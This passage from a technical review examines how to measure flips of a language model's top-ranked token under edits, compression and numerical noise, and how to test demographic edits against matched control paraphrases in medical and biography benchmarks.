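Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, used the same classes to compare trained models with their base models. They gave an explicit formula for a token's rank, which is one plus the number of tokens with a strictly higher logit. Two tokens that tie for first place, as can happen in low-precision number formats, therefore both have rank 1. If the original top token *a* ties with *b* in the altered context and the software picks *b*, the experimenter will count a flip even though *a* still has rank 1.

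### Where new top-ranked tokens come from

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, examined how far new top-ranked tokens had risen in the ranking, again by comparing models. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. SimpleRL was trained with a conservative method, and DAPO with one that allows larger changes. They had each trained model write answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, then calculated the JS divergence between that model and the base model at every position in the text. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

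At positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top-1 token was among the base model's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. These figures include the around 30% of positions where the base model already ranked that token first, so there was no flip. Excluding those, roughly 86% of the flips for SimpleRL and 71% for DAPO promoted a token from second or third place. Even under DAPO, only about 5% of the top-1 tokens at positions above the 0.1 threshold had a base probability below 1%.

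Meng and colleagues' figures describe flips only at positions where the distribution changed a great deal, and near ties may behave differently. About three in ten large divergences came without a flip, and some flips come with small divergences. The flip in the five-token example has a JS divergence of 0.030, so their threshold would have excluded it.

They also tested whether the changed tokens mattered for solving the problems. One model wrote the solution, but the other model supplied the next token wherever the two models' distributions differed enough. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished alone. The table gives the average number of swaps per solution that changed a token, and the accuracy before and after.

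| Main model | Source of swapped tokens | AIME 2024: swaps | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2025: swaps | AIME 2025: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2% → over 25% | 13 | 5.3% → over 14% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 25.5% → under 8.3% | 31 | 12.7% → under 4% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 8.2% → over 44% | 230 | 5% → over 33% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 44.8% → under 8.5% | 181 | 32% → under 4.5% |

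Swapping between 1.5% and 10.1% of the tokens was enough to recover or remove the whole benefit of training. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so no single token was decisive. Many of the tokens taken from the base model looked reasonable to a reader.

This is good evidence that a few token choices can change an answer. It is weaker evidence that the base model was close to solving the problems by itself, because the trained model had to run throughout to choose where to swap and which token to insert. The swapped tokens were also sampled at random, so some were not top-1 flips. And because the swaps brought in a second set of weights, the accuracy figures can't be applied to flips caused by editing a prompt. The method of checking how high a new top-1 token already ranked in the other list can still be used for those flips.

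### Which kinds of token move when the prompt changes

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a token-flip experiment because it kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. He, Wu and Wang had models write 400 solutions to 100 mathematics questions. They scored each solution again, token by token, with an added statement that a verifier had judged the solution correct and brilliant, or incorrect and terrible. The solution's text stayed the same, as in teacher forcing.

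Depending on the model's size, 82% to 85% of tokens changed by less than 0.05 in log-probability under both the praise and the condemnation. Of the tokens that changed by more than this under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction both times. An experimenter who added only the praise could easily mistake this general reaction to a verdict for a reaction to good news, which is a strong argument for including an opposite statement as a control.

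The tokens that most often changed by more than 0.1 included "The", "But", "So", "Let" and "Therefore", along with full stops and commas. Those that most often stayed within 0.01 included digits, plus signs and equals signs. This makes sense because a writer can begin a sentence in many ways, but after "12 + 5 = 1" the next digit must be 7.

He and colleagues' lists give counts rather than rates, so common tokens can top several lists at once. With the praise added, "The" had 12,980 large changes and 66,152 near-zero ones, which means about 16% of its occurrences changed a lot, leaving aside changes of intermediate size. The digit "1" had 152,042 near-zero changes and too few large ones to reach either top-ten list of large changes, so its rate was at most about 2%. Large changes were therefore much more common for "The" than for "1", but most occurrences of "The" still barely changed. *Sparse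 but Critical* found a similar pattern for "the" between trained and base models, which suggests that a token's position in the text matters more than the token itself.

These are changes in log-probability, and He and colleagues did not count flips. A change of 0.1 multiplies a probability by about 1.1, which would raise a token from 40% to 44%. In the five-token example, token a fell by 0.16 and lost the top rank only because token b was close behind. Still, a solution full of arithmetic will probably have a lower flip rate than an essay under the same edit, because it has more positions where only one token fits. Flip rates from different kinds of text are hard to compare unless the experimenter breaks them down by type of token.

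### Variants of the same word

A vocabulary often contains several tokens for one word. *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models* (Peng, An and Shang, 2025) lists some from the open model Llama 3, including "echo" with and without a leading space. If an edit changes the top-1 token from "Yes" to "yes", the test counts a flip although the answer is the same. Variants can also take up most of a short top-k list, leaving little room for different words.

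One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all variants of a word before ranking, which can change the top result. Suppose "No" has a probability of .40, "Yes" .35 and "yes" .15. The top-1 token is "No", but the word "yes" has a total of .50. Greedy decoding would still output "No", so the experimenter should decide beforehand whether the question is about tokens or words, and ideally report both.

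Merging works only for tokens that are complete words. In Lin and colleagues' data, the token "Rem" was the start of "Remember", but it could also begin "Remove". A flip to or from a fragment may therefore not be enough to identify the word the model would have written. To find out, the experimenter has to let the model generate a few more tokens in each context.

### Similar tokens in the middle ranks

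A language model's last step compares a vector that represents the context with a fixed vector for each token, and a closer match gives a higher logit. Tokens with similar vectors therefore tend to rise together, whether or not they all fit the context. Peng and colleagues asked a model for black and white animals and found that "P", the start of "Panda", ranked first. Other capital letters followed, including "Q" in fourth place and "X" in fifth, while "Sk", the start of "Skunk", ranked 43rd.

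To measure the bias, they sorted the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into 1,024 clusters of similar tokens. For 60 prompts of this kind, they had the model complete an answer from each token ranked 11 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was correct. Averaged over the 12 subject areas, tokens that shared a cluster with one of the top ten led to a correct answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the other tokens. Yet the tokens that shared a cluster had the better average rank in every area.

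This is a reason to keep k small. When an edit changes the top-1 token from one capital letter to another, the other letters may stay near the top and keep the top-50 overlap high. But dozens of letters may drop in rank together if the edit changes "P" to "The", and the overlap would then count one change in the context many times. Peng and colleagues found the top few tokens generally accurate, so overlap at a depth of 3 or 5 is less prone to this problem.

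### Interfaces that return few or no probabilities

With an open model, the experimenter can calculate every token's probability, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. Meng and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing JS divergence, which still works when the lists are truncated and some tokens appear in only one of them. Interfaces to commercial models may return probabilities for only a few top tokens, or for none. Providers change these limits, so it helps to check the current documentation before choosing a measure.

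A short list is enough to detect a flip and to calculate overlap up to its length. If A's top-1 token is missing from B's list, we know only that its rank there is greater than k. Short lists also leave total variation distance very uncertain. In the five-token example, the top-3 lists leave out 15% of the probability in A and 13% in B. With a larger vocabulary, that remainder could lie on the same tokens or on entirely different ones, so the true distance could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.36. Rescaling each list to sum to 1 gives a single estimate of 0.26, but the distance between the full distributions is 0.18.

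If the interface returns only text but allows greedy decoding, the experimenter can still see the top-1 token. Without greedy decoding, the experimenter has to estimate the probabilities by sampling the next token many times. In context B, b leads a by .38 to .34, and a gap of that size takes about 1,800 samples to reach two standard errors. If the model writes hidden reasoning before it replies, the first visible token follows text that may differ between the two runs, so a difference in that token could come from the reasoning as well as from the edit.

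## How a shift in scores produces a flip

Changing the context shifts the logits of all tokens. Another token replaces the top-ranked one if its logit rises, relative to the top-ranked token's, by more than the initial gap between them, so whether a flip occurs depends on the initial gaps as well as the size of the shifts.

### The flip condition

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ in the baseline context, and let $\Delta z_v$ be the amount by which the altered context changes it. Suppose token a ranks first in the baseline. It stays ahead of a rival j when $z_a + \Delta z_a > z_j + \Delta z_j$, which rearranges to

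$$z_a - z_j > \Delta z_j - \Delta z_a$$

The left side is a's lead over j, and the right side is the amount j gains on a. Token a stays first only if the inequality holds for every rival. If j gains exactly as much as it was behind, the two tokens tie.

The five-token example from the previous section shows why the whole list matters. The logarithms of the probability ratios give the leads and the gains:

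| Rival | a's lead in the baseline | Rival's gain on a | Overtakes a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.29 | 0.40 | Yes |
| c | 0.98 | -0.94 | No |
| d | 1.39 | -0.06 | No |
| e | 2.08 | 1.26 | No |

Token e gained about three times as much as b did, but b started much closer and took first place.

A flip depends only on the differences between logits, so a rival token's logit can rise a lot without gaining much on the top token's. In Niu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a true sentence of the same type as the question raised the logit of the sentence's final word by 4.08 on average, but it also raised the correct answer's logit by 0.75. The average gap between them therefore shrank by 3.33, from 7.78 to 4.45.

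In the example from Jiang and colleagues, deleting "and" raised the score of "significant" by about 0.53 relative to "complete", which turned a deficit of 0.17 into a lead of 0.35. The same shift would not have caused a flip if "complete" had started more than 0.53 ahead, which corresponds to more than about 1.7 times the probability of "significant". Since "significant" started at 12.1%, "complete" would have had to start above 20.5%, and it started at 14.4%.

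### How much probability has to move

A flip also requires a minimum change in the probabilities. Write p for the baseline distribution and q for the altered one. Let a be the top-1 token in the baseline, b the runner-up, and $\delta = p(a) - p(b)$ the gap between them. Suppose another token j ranks first in the altered context. Since $p(j) \le p(b)$ and $q(j) \ge q(a)$,

$$\delta \;\le\; p(a) - p(j) \;\le\; [\,p(a) - q(a)\,] + [\,q(j) - p(j)\,]$$

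The first bracket is the probability that a lost, and the second is the probability that j gained. Total variation distance equals the total loss of all the tokens that fell, and also the total gain of all the tokens that rose. Neither bracket can be larger than that, so $\delta \le 2\,\text{TV}$, or

$$\text{TV} \ge \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Felicio gives this proof and checked the result at 2.76 million positions where the top-1 token had changed. The result held at all of them. Because it was already proven, the check mainly confirms that the measurements were sound.

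The smallest shift that erases a lead moves half the gap in probability from the leader to the runner-up. For example, probabilities of .52 and .48 become tied at .50 after a total variation of .02, and any further movement toward the runner-up causes a flip. In the deleted "and" example, the gap was 2.3 percentage points, so the minimum was 1.15 points, but "Complete" alone lost 5.9 points.

### Large changes without a flip

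A flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the top two probabilities, so a large change in the distribution can leave the top-1 token the same. If two tokens go from .95 and .05 to .55 and .45, the total variation is .40, but a flip would have needed at least .45, half the original gap of .90. If two tokens at .501 and .499 swap probabilities, the top-1 token changes with a total variation of .002, which is 200 times smaller than in the first example.

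Moving more than half the gap makes a flip possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the probability may move among other tokens. Suppose the top-1 token has 2% and 98 other tokens have 1% each. If the altered context gives that 98% to 98 different tokens, still at 1% each, the total variation is 0.98 but the top-1 token stays the same. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues don't rely on Jensen-Shannon divergence alone to identify pivot words, because the distribution may change among tokens unrelated to the word the model wrote.

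In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that takes a text, a question and some named options and gives each option a probability. Deleting six layers changed only 0.9% of its decisions on the kind of questions it was trained on, but its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Dividing all the scores by a single temperature, which leaves their order unchanged, reduced the error to 3.6%, so most of the damage was to the scale of the scores. The same deletion changed 9.1% of decisions on public benchmark questions unlike its training data.

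Knowing whether the top-ranked token flipped at a single position is therefore no substitute for measuring how much the scores changed, or vice versa. Over thousands of positions, though, the two may be closely related.

### Predicting the flip rate from margins

Suppose an alteration shifts every margin by 0.2, upwards at half the positions and downwards at the other half. Only positions with a margin below 0.2 can flip, and only if the shift is downwards. If margins close to zero have a density of 0.1, meaning that 1% of positions have a margin below 0.1 and 2% have one below 0.2, then 1% of positions will flip. Felicio's general formula is

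$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|}{2}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins at zero and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$ is the average size of the shift in the margin. In one estimate for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, $\rho(0)$ was 0.097, close to the value in the example.

The formula assumes that margins shift upwards as often as downwards, that the size of the shift does not depend on the starting margin, and that the shifts are small compared with the spread of margins. It also excludes exact ties.

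Felicio tested such relations on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included rounding the weights, setting some of them to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. Each copy processed the same text as the original model under teacher forcing. At positions with narrow margins, a median of 50.4% of the shifts were downwards, so the first assumption held well. The median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09, depending on the type of text.

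The formula matches the total number of flips better than it matches individual flips. It covers only flips in which the second-ranked token moves into first place, which made up a median of 87% of flips. In the rest, a token ranked third or lower moved into first place.

A small logit shift of size ε changes the margin in proportion to ε and KL divergence in proportion to ε², because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing changes. The flip rate should therefore grow with the square root of KL divergence, so four times the divergence means about twice as many flips. Felicio fitted the power, predicted to be 0.5, for each pairing of a model with a type of text, and the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.53.

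The relation is much less useful for comparing different texts. The number of flips for a given KL divergence varied about fourfold between pairings, mostly because reported divergences are averaged over positions before the square root is taken. Suppose two texts have an average divergence of 0.01. In the first, every position has a divergence of 0.01, so the square root is 0.1 everywhere. In the second, a quarter of positions have a divergence of 0.04 and the rest have none, so the square root averages 0.05. With similar margins, the second text would have about half as many flips.

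The difference is large enough that text with a higher KL divergence can have a lower flip rate. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with a copy whose weights they had rounded to a 4-bit format. On ordinary web text, the KL divergence was 0.045 and the top-1 token changed at 10.7% of positions. On school mathematics problems, the divergence was 0.079 and the top-1 token changed at 8.3% of positions.

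Felicio found that the flip rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. At the median ratio, an average total variation of 0.04 corresponds to a flip rate of about 4.2%.

A two-token case shows where a ratio near 1 could come from. If the leader has probability $p$, a small shift $\Delta g$ in the margin changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,|\Delta g|$. This change is largest at a tie and tiny when the model is nearly certain. Since $p(1-p)$ is the slope of $p$ as a function of the margin, its integral from zero to infinity equals the total rise in $p$ from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/2. If margins are evenly spread, the average total variation is therefore $\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|/2$, the same as the predicted flip rate.

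Real predictions differ from this case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. In Felicio's data, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The proof about half the gap doesn't imply a ratio near 1, because the proof would have allowed about six times as many flips as typically occurred.

### Where the predictions failed

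Felicio registered predictions for two further tests before collecting the data. The first test used eight models from the main study on Python code, which the main study had not included. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. Three predictions involving KL divergence each failed for at least half of the models. One of these, that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common curve, failed for all eight.

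The second test used three new models and included compression software that people actually use. The ratio stayed in the expected range for 37 of 38 copies made with that software or released by the developer. On code, however, the median ratio fell below the registered minimum of 0.99, to 0.987 for Granite and 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo. When Felicio used one type of text to predict the flip rate on another, the median error was 9.5% to 15.6% for total variation and 34% to 53% for KL divergence. The error for Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10% for total variation.

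The square-root relation does not hold for very large alterations. When Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits, between 94% and 100% of top-1 tokens changed, so the flip rate could hardly rise further.

Khan and Tiwari's tests on Laya were less favourable. For rounded weights, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92 on familiar kinds of question, but total variation was a poor guide to flips after layer deletion. On unfamiliar questions, the median ratio was 1.75; they had predicted less than 0.6. The original margin was still a good guide to which decisions would change. Given one decision that flipped under 4-bit rounding and one that didn't, the first had the smaller margin about 91% of the time. Laya chooses from a short list of options instead of a full vocabulary, and most of the questions were synthetic, so the evidence about ordinary language models is indirect.

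### Why a changed context may behave differently

These experiments changed the model's weights, while a token-flip experiment changes the text. The flip condition and the half-gap minimum apply to both because they are arithmetic. The margin-density formula depends on its three assumptions, and a change of context may break all of them.

Contextual entrainment biases the shifts toward the added word, because adding a word to the context tends to raise its score more than the scores of other tokens. The flip rate would be twice what the formula predicts if every shift reduced the margin, and zero if every shift increased it.

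The other assumptions can fail just as badly. Changing "The capital of France is" to "The capital of Italy is" should move a competent model from "Paris" to "Rome" however large the original margin was, yet the formula treats a position with a large margin as safe from a flip. The same change may hardly affect the model's predictions elsewhere in the text.

Felicio advises checking the relation before applying it even to fine-tuning, and edited prompts differ more from the original tests than fine-tuning does. A paraphrase or a punctuation change may act more like small random noise, but that needs measuring too. An experimenter with full probabilities can compute the ratio of flips to total variation for the control edits and for the edit under study. If the ratios differ, that would suggest the edit under study moves probability in a more targeted way.

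### Flips caused by compression

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It can change many top-1 tokens while leaving benchmark scores almost the same. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the top-1 token changed at between 8.3% and 12.7% of positions, depending on the text, but average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

They traced the limited damage to two causes. First, the error each layer adds tends to oppose the error it receives from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. Second, quantization turned the model's final vector by about 12.5 degrees on average, but the angle between that vector and a typical token's fixed vector changed by only 0.16 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the turn is in directions that don't affect a given token's score.

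The scores of the highest-ranked tokens changed least in relative terms, but even a small relative change can exceed a narrow margin. If a logit of 20 falls by 2%, it loses 0.4, which would be enough to overturn the lead of 0.17 in the deleted "and" example.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that KL divergence correlates well with flips between a model and its compressed copy. It counts only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right as flips, not changes from one wrong option to another. For token flips, Felicio found that the flip rate is a poor predictor of the change in accuracy. Two methods of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

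In a token-flip experiment, a compressed copy of a model counts as a different model. If its top-1 token differs from the original's at one position in ten, some of the flips caused by an edit will probably differ too. The experimenter should run both contexts on the same copy and state which copy was used.

### Exact ties and rounding

The arithmetic inside a model can also cause flips when neither the weights nor the text has changed. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format, stores only seven binary digits after the leading 1, so logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart, and those between 32 and 64 can only take values 0.25 apart. Two logits that differ by less than a step can easily round to the same value, which produces the exact ties described earlier. In Felicio's data, these ties accounted for most of the flips when the alteration was very small.

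Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give an example of a flip between two bfloat16 runs on the same question:

| Token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

In the first run, the logit of "know" leads by 0.125, which is exactly one rounding step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second run, the two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding one logit up or down by a single step would explain the whole change. Both tokens have a probability well above 40%, so even a high-probability token can lose the top rank through rounding when the runner-up is close behind.

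Such flips are rare at any one position but become likely over a long text. If 0.19% of steps flip, as in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching test, and the flips are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 tokens is about 85%. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of thought, on mathematics problems under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its solutions diverged at some point on over 90% of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

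Runs on four GPUs tended to vary more than runs on two, probably because splitting the work differently changes the order of addition. Runs with smaller batches also tended to vary more than runs with larger ones, so using a small batch doesn't by itself remove rounding noise.

Thinking Machines argues that the main cause of this variation is the changing batch size, described earlier. It accepts that the effect people often blame, parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, is real. The post, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), adds that servers using ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

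The remedy is for the software to perform each request's additions in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, one prompt produced three or four different outputs in normal mode as the batch size varied. In a harder test with a mix of prompts of different lengths cut from the same long text, one length produced up to 18 different outputs. Deterministic mode produced a single output for each prompt in every test. It was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

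In deterministic mode, the same context always gives the same result, including any rounding error. If an edit changes the gap between two nearly tied tokens' scores by less than that error, the experimenter may see a reproducible flip that would disappear in more precise arithmetic.

### Checking for numerical noise

The quick check suggested earlier, repeating identical inputs, works better under the conditions of the real experiment, including any variation in batch size. Flips between identical inputs give an estimate of the noise. Khan and Tiwari ran this check on Laya in 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size and the order of the inputs, and found no flips in 2,294 decisions. Switching from 32-bit to bfloat16 changed 0.2% of decisions on familiar questions and 2.2% on unfamiliar ones, so it makes sense to measure the noise on the text under study.

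Using 32-bit arithmetic and a fixed batch size reduces the noise. Both contexts should also run on the same hardware. According to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which used 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic and kept divergence below 3.4%. A less demanding option is to use 32 bits only for the final calculation of the logits, as Felicio did to analyze margins. This removes most exact ties, but errors from earlier layers remain.

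A report of a flip should give the margin in both contexts. If the top two tokens swap places, the swing between them is the sum of the two margins. In the deleted "and" example, the swing was about 0.5. If "complete" had led by 0.02 before the deletion and "significant" by 0.03 after it, the swing would have been 0.05, small enough for bfloat16 rounding to produce. Rerunning the flips with small swings in 32-bit arithmetic shows which ones still occur, and takes much less compute than rerunning the whole experiment.

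## Counting flips against a control

Rerunning a flip in more precise arithmetic can rule out rounding as its cause, but almost any other edit might have caused the same flip. The flip rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate for a control edit, such as rewording an unrelated sentence. Suppose changing a patient's sex in a set of prompts flips the top-1 token on 9% of them. If the control edit also causes flips on 9%, the experiment gives no evidence that the patient's sex matters more than any other detail. If the control edit causes flips on only 1%, the patient's sex probably does matter more.

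### Gender swaps and paraphrases in medical questions

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, made this comparison using answer flips instead of token flips, on 919 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam benchmark. Each question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis. They left out questions where the patient's sex is clinically relevant, so changing it should not change the answer. The target edit swapped every gendered word, such as "he" and "male". For the control edit, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap.

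| Model | Answer flips after gender swap | Answer flips after paraphrase | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

A p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two edits had the same effect. The paper's headline figures are 14.9% and 14.1%, and its introduction attributes the gender-swap result to DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model. But the appendix shows that both figures come from the 8B model in the table, a much smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The gap between the two figures is seven questions out of 919.

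The 70B model's top answer changed slightly more often under the gender swap than under the control, by 13 questions. This is fairly weak evidence, because a two-sided test would roughly double the one-sided p-value, to 0.08. JS divergence between the answer probabilities gave a somewhat clearer result, with a one-sided p-value of 0.016.

Yang and colleagues describe the underlying problem in terms of causal inference. An experimenter can change a patient's sex only by changing words, and can do so in many ways, such as swapping pronouns or stating the sex outright. If these versions have different effects on the model, "the effect of the patient's sex" has no single value. A control edit shows how much of the change an ordinary rewording could explain, but it doesn't solve this problem.

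### A paired test on 1,000 prompts

If every prompt receives both edits, the experimenter can compare the two results prompt by prompt. Suppose 1,000 prompts give these counts:

| | Flip under control edit | No flip under control edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip under target edit | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| No flip under target edit | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The flip rates are 9% for the target edit and 7% for the control. The 30 prompts that flipped under both edits and the 870 that flipped under neither don't show which edit causes more flips, so the comparison depends on the 100 that flipped under only one. If the two edits were equally likely to cause flips, each of these 100 prompts would have a 50% chance of having flipped under the target edit rather than the control.

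McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, turns the split into a single number:

$$\frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4$$

Without a correction for small samples, this gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.046. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 100 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, which is about 0.057. The two p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, even though they describe the same evidence. Reporting the difference of 2 percentage points with its 95% confidence interval, about 0.04 to 3.96 points, is more informative.

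Treating the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts would give a p-value of about 0.10. Some prompts flip easily under any edit, and the paired test removes this shared variation. A one-sided test would halve the exact p-value to 0.028, so the experimenter should choose a one-sided or two-sided test before seeing the data.

The test also doesn't account for which token ranked first. For the 30 prompts that flipped under both edits, the two edits may have produced different top tokens, so recording the tokens is useful too.

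Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap instead, which works for many measures besides flip rates. They drew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to form a new set of the same size, and calculated both flip rates on it. They kept each prompt together with both of its results, which preserves the pairing. They did this 10,000 times for the medical exam questions. The one-sided p-value is the share of these sets in which the target edit caused no more flips than the control.

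### Matching the size of the edit

Larger rewordings cause more flips. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions so that between 5% and 60% of the tokens changed, then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. A target edit that changes 3% of the tokens would therefore look harmless next to a paraphrase that changes 20%, even if the edit had a real effect.

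To match the sizes, they counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into the edited one, and divided the total by the original length. GPT-5.2 then had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that figure. For one 58-token description, the gender swap changed one token, and the matched paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

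They used these matched controls to reanalyse MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark. MedPerturb had concluded that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The benchmark has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic and needs resources such as lab tests. The four edits swapped the gender, removed it, added uncertain language such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as "really" and exclamations. Testing each edit and question on two Llama 3.1 models with five measures of change gave 120 tests.

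At a threshold of 0.05, 120 tests of effects that don't exist would produce six false positives on average. Yang and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They applied it within groups of 12 tests, which lowered the threshold to about 0.004 and the expected number of false positives across all 120 to 0.5.

Only five tests passed, all for colourful language on the 8B model. None of the gender tests passed. On the question about managing at home, the share of descriptions with a flip was 17 percentage points higher for colourful language than for the paraphrase. The five results all come from one edit, one model and two questions, so they are not independent.

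With only 100 descriptions, the flip test would probably have missed a target edit whose true flip rate was just two or three percentage points above the paraphrase's. Even if no description flipped only under the paraphrase, at least six would have had to flip only under the target edit for the bootstrap to pass the corrected threshold.

The matching also worked less well for large edits. The uncertain and colourful versions typically changed more than half of the tokens. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of paraphrases came within the tolerance, and all the misses changed too few tokens. The control was therefore too mild, which may have exaggerated the result for colourful language. Half of the paraphrases for colourful language reached at least 97% of the intended size, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole effect. For the gender edits, 98% of paraphrases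 were within the tolerance.

### Shifts too small to cause flips

An edit can change a model's scores consistently without causing many flips, because most shifts are smaller than the margin. Yang and colleagues found a clear example in Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies. They gave 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses to Qwen3-32B, asked whether each person was a professor (A) or a nurse (B), and recorded the difference between the logits of "A" and "B". This is closer to a token-flip experiment than their medical tests, because a flip here means that "A" and "B" changed order.

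The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for matched paraphrases. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49 on average. If the two professions had been equally likely, that shift would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. For most biographies, though, one profession was far more likely than the other. The logit differences had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer.

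Counting flips could easily have missed this bias. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate in Qwen3-8B was only 0.3 points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase (p = 0.093), but the JS divergence was also higher for the gender swap, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Divergence can detect shifts too small to cause a flip, which helps most when nearly all the answers are the same. In the MedPerturb tests, the 8B model answered "yes" to the question about resources on 99 of 100 unedited descriptions, so a flip rate could measure little.

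JS and KL divergence don't show direction, because they are positive whether the probability moves toward "professor" or toward "nurse". To measure direction, Yang and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the logit difference for biography $i$, $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and -1 if it made the person male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the gender change doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average signed shift, and its negative value means the female version made "professor" less likely.

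Suppose a paraphrase shifts the logit difference by +0.5 on one biography and -0.5 on another, while changing the person to female shifts it by -0.5 on both. The average size of the shift is 0.5 for both edits, so an unsigned measure may find no difference. The signed average is 0 for the paraphrase and -0.5 for the change to female.

This weakens one of the paper's null results. DiscrimEval is a benchmark of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in the 70B Llama model, yet none of the 14 demographic changes passed the corrected test against a paraphrase. The tests compared only the size of the changes or how often the answers agreed, so they couldn't distinguish a consistent preference from a paraphrase effect of the same size that raised the log-odds in some scenarios and lowered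 them in others. A better test would subtract the paraphrase's signed shift from the demographic one in each scenario and check whether the average difference is zero.

The paraphrase's shift may not average out. On Q-Pain, a set of questions about pain treatment, paraphrases significantly changed GPT-2 Large's average probability of denying treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons, while changes of race or gender did so in only five. Paraphrasing also had a significant effect in four of those five, but the two effects may have differed in size or even direction.

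### The choice of control

A paraphrase is itself an edit with its own side effects, so a different control could lead to a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues repeated the MedPerturb tests with the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." in front of each description. The table shows how much higher the flip rate was for the target edit than for each control, in percentage points, on the question about managing at home.

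| Target edit and model | Compared with matched paraphrase | Compared with fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language, 8B | 17 | 26 |
| Colourful language, 70B | 2 | 10 |
| Uncertain language, 8B | 0 | 12 |
| Uncertain language, 70B | 0 | 8 |
| Gender swap, 8B | 0 | 2 |
| Gender swap, 70B | 0 | 1 |

The style edits look much stronger when the control is the fixed sentence, because that sentence changes far fewer tokens than the edits do. The choice of control hardly affects the result for gender.

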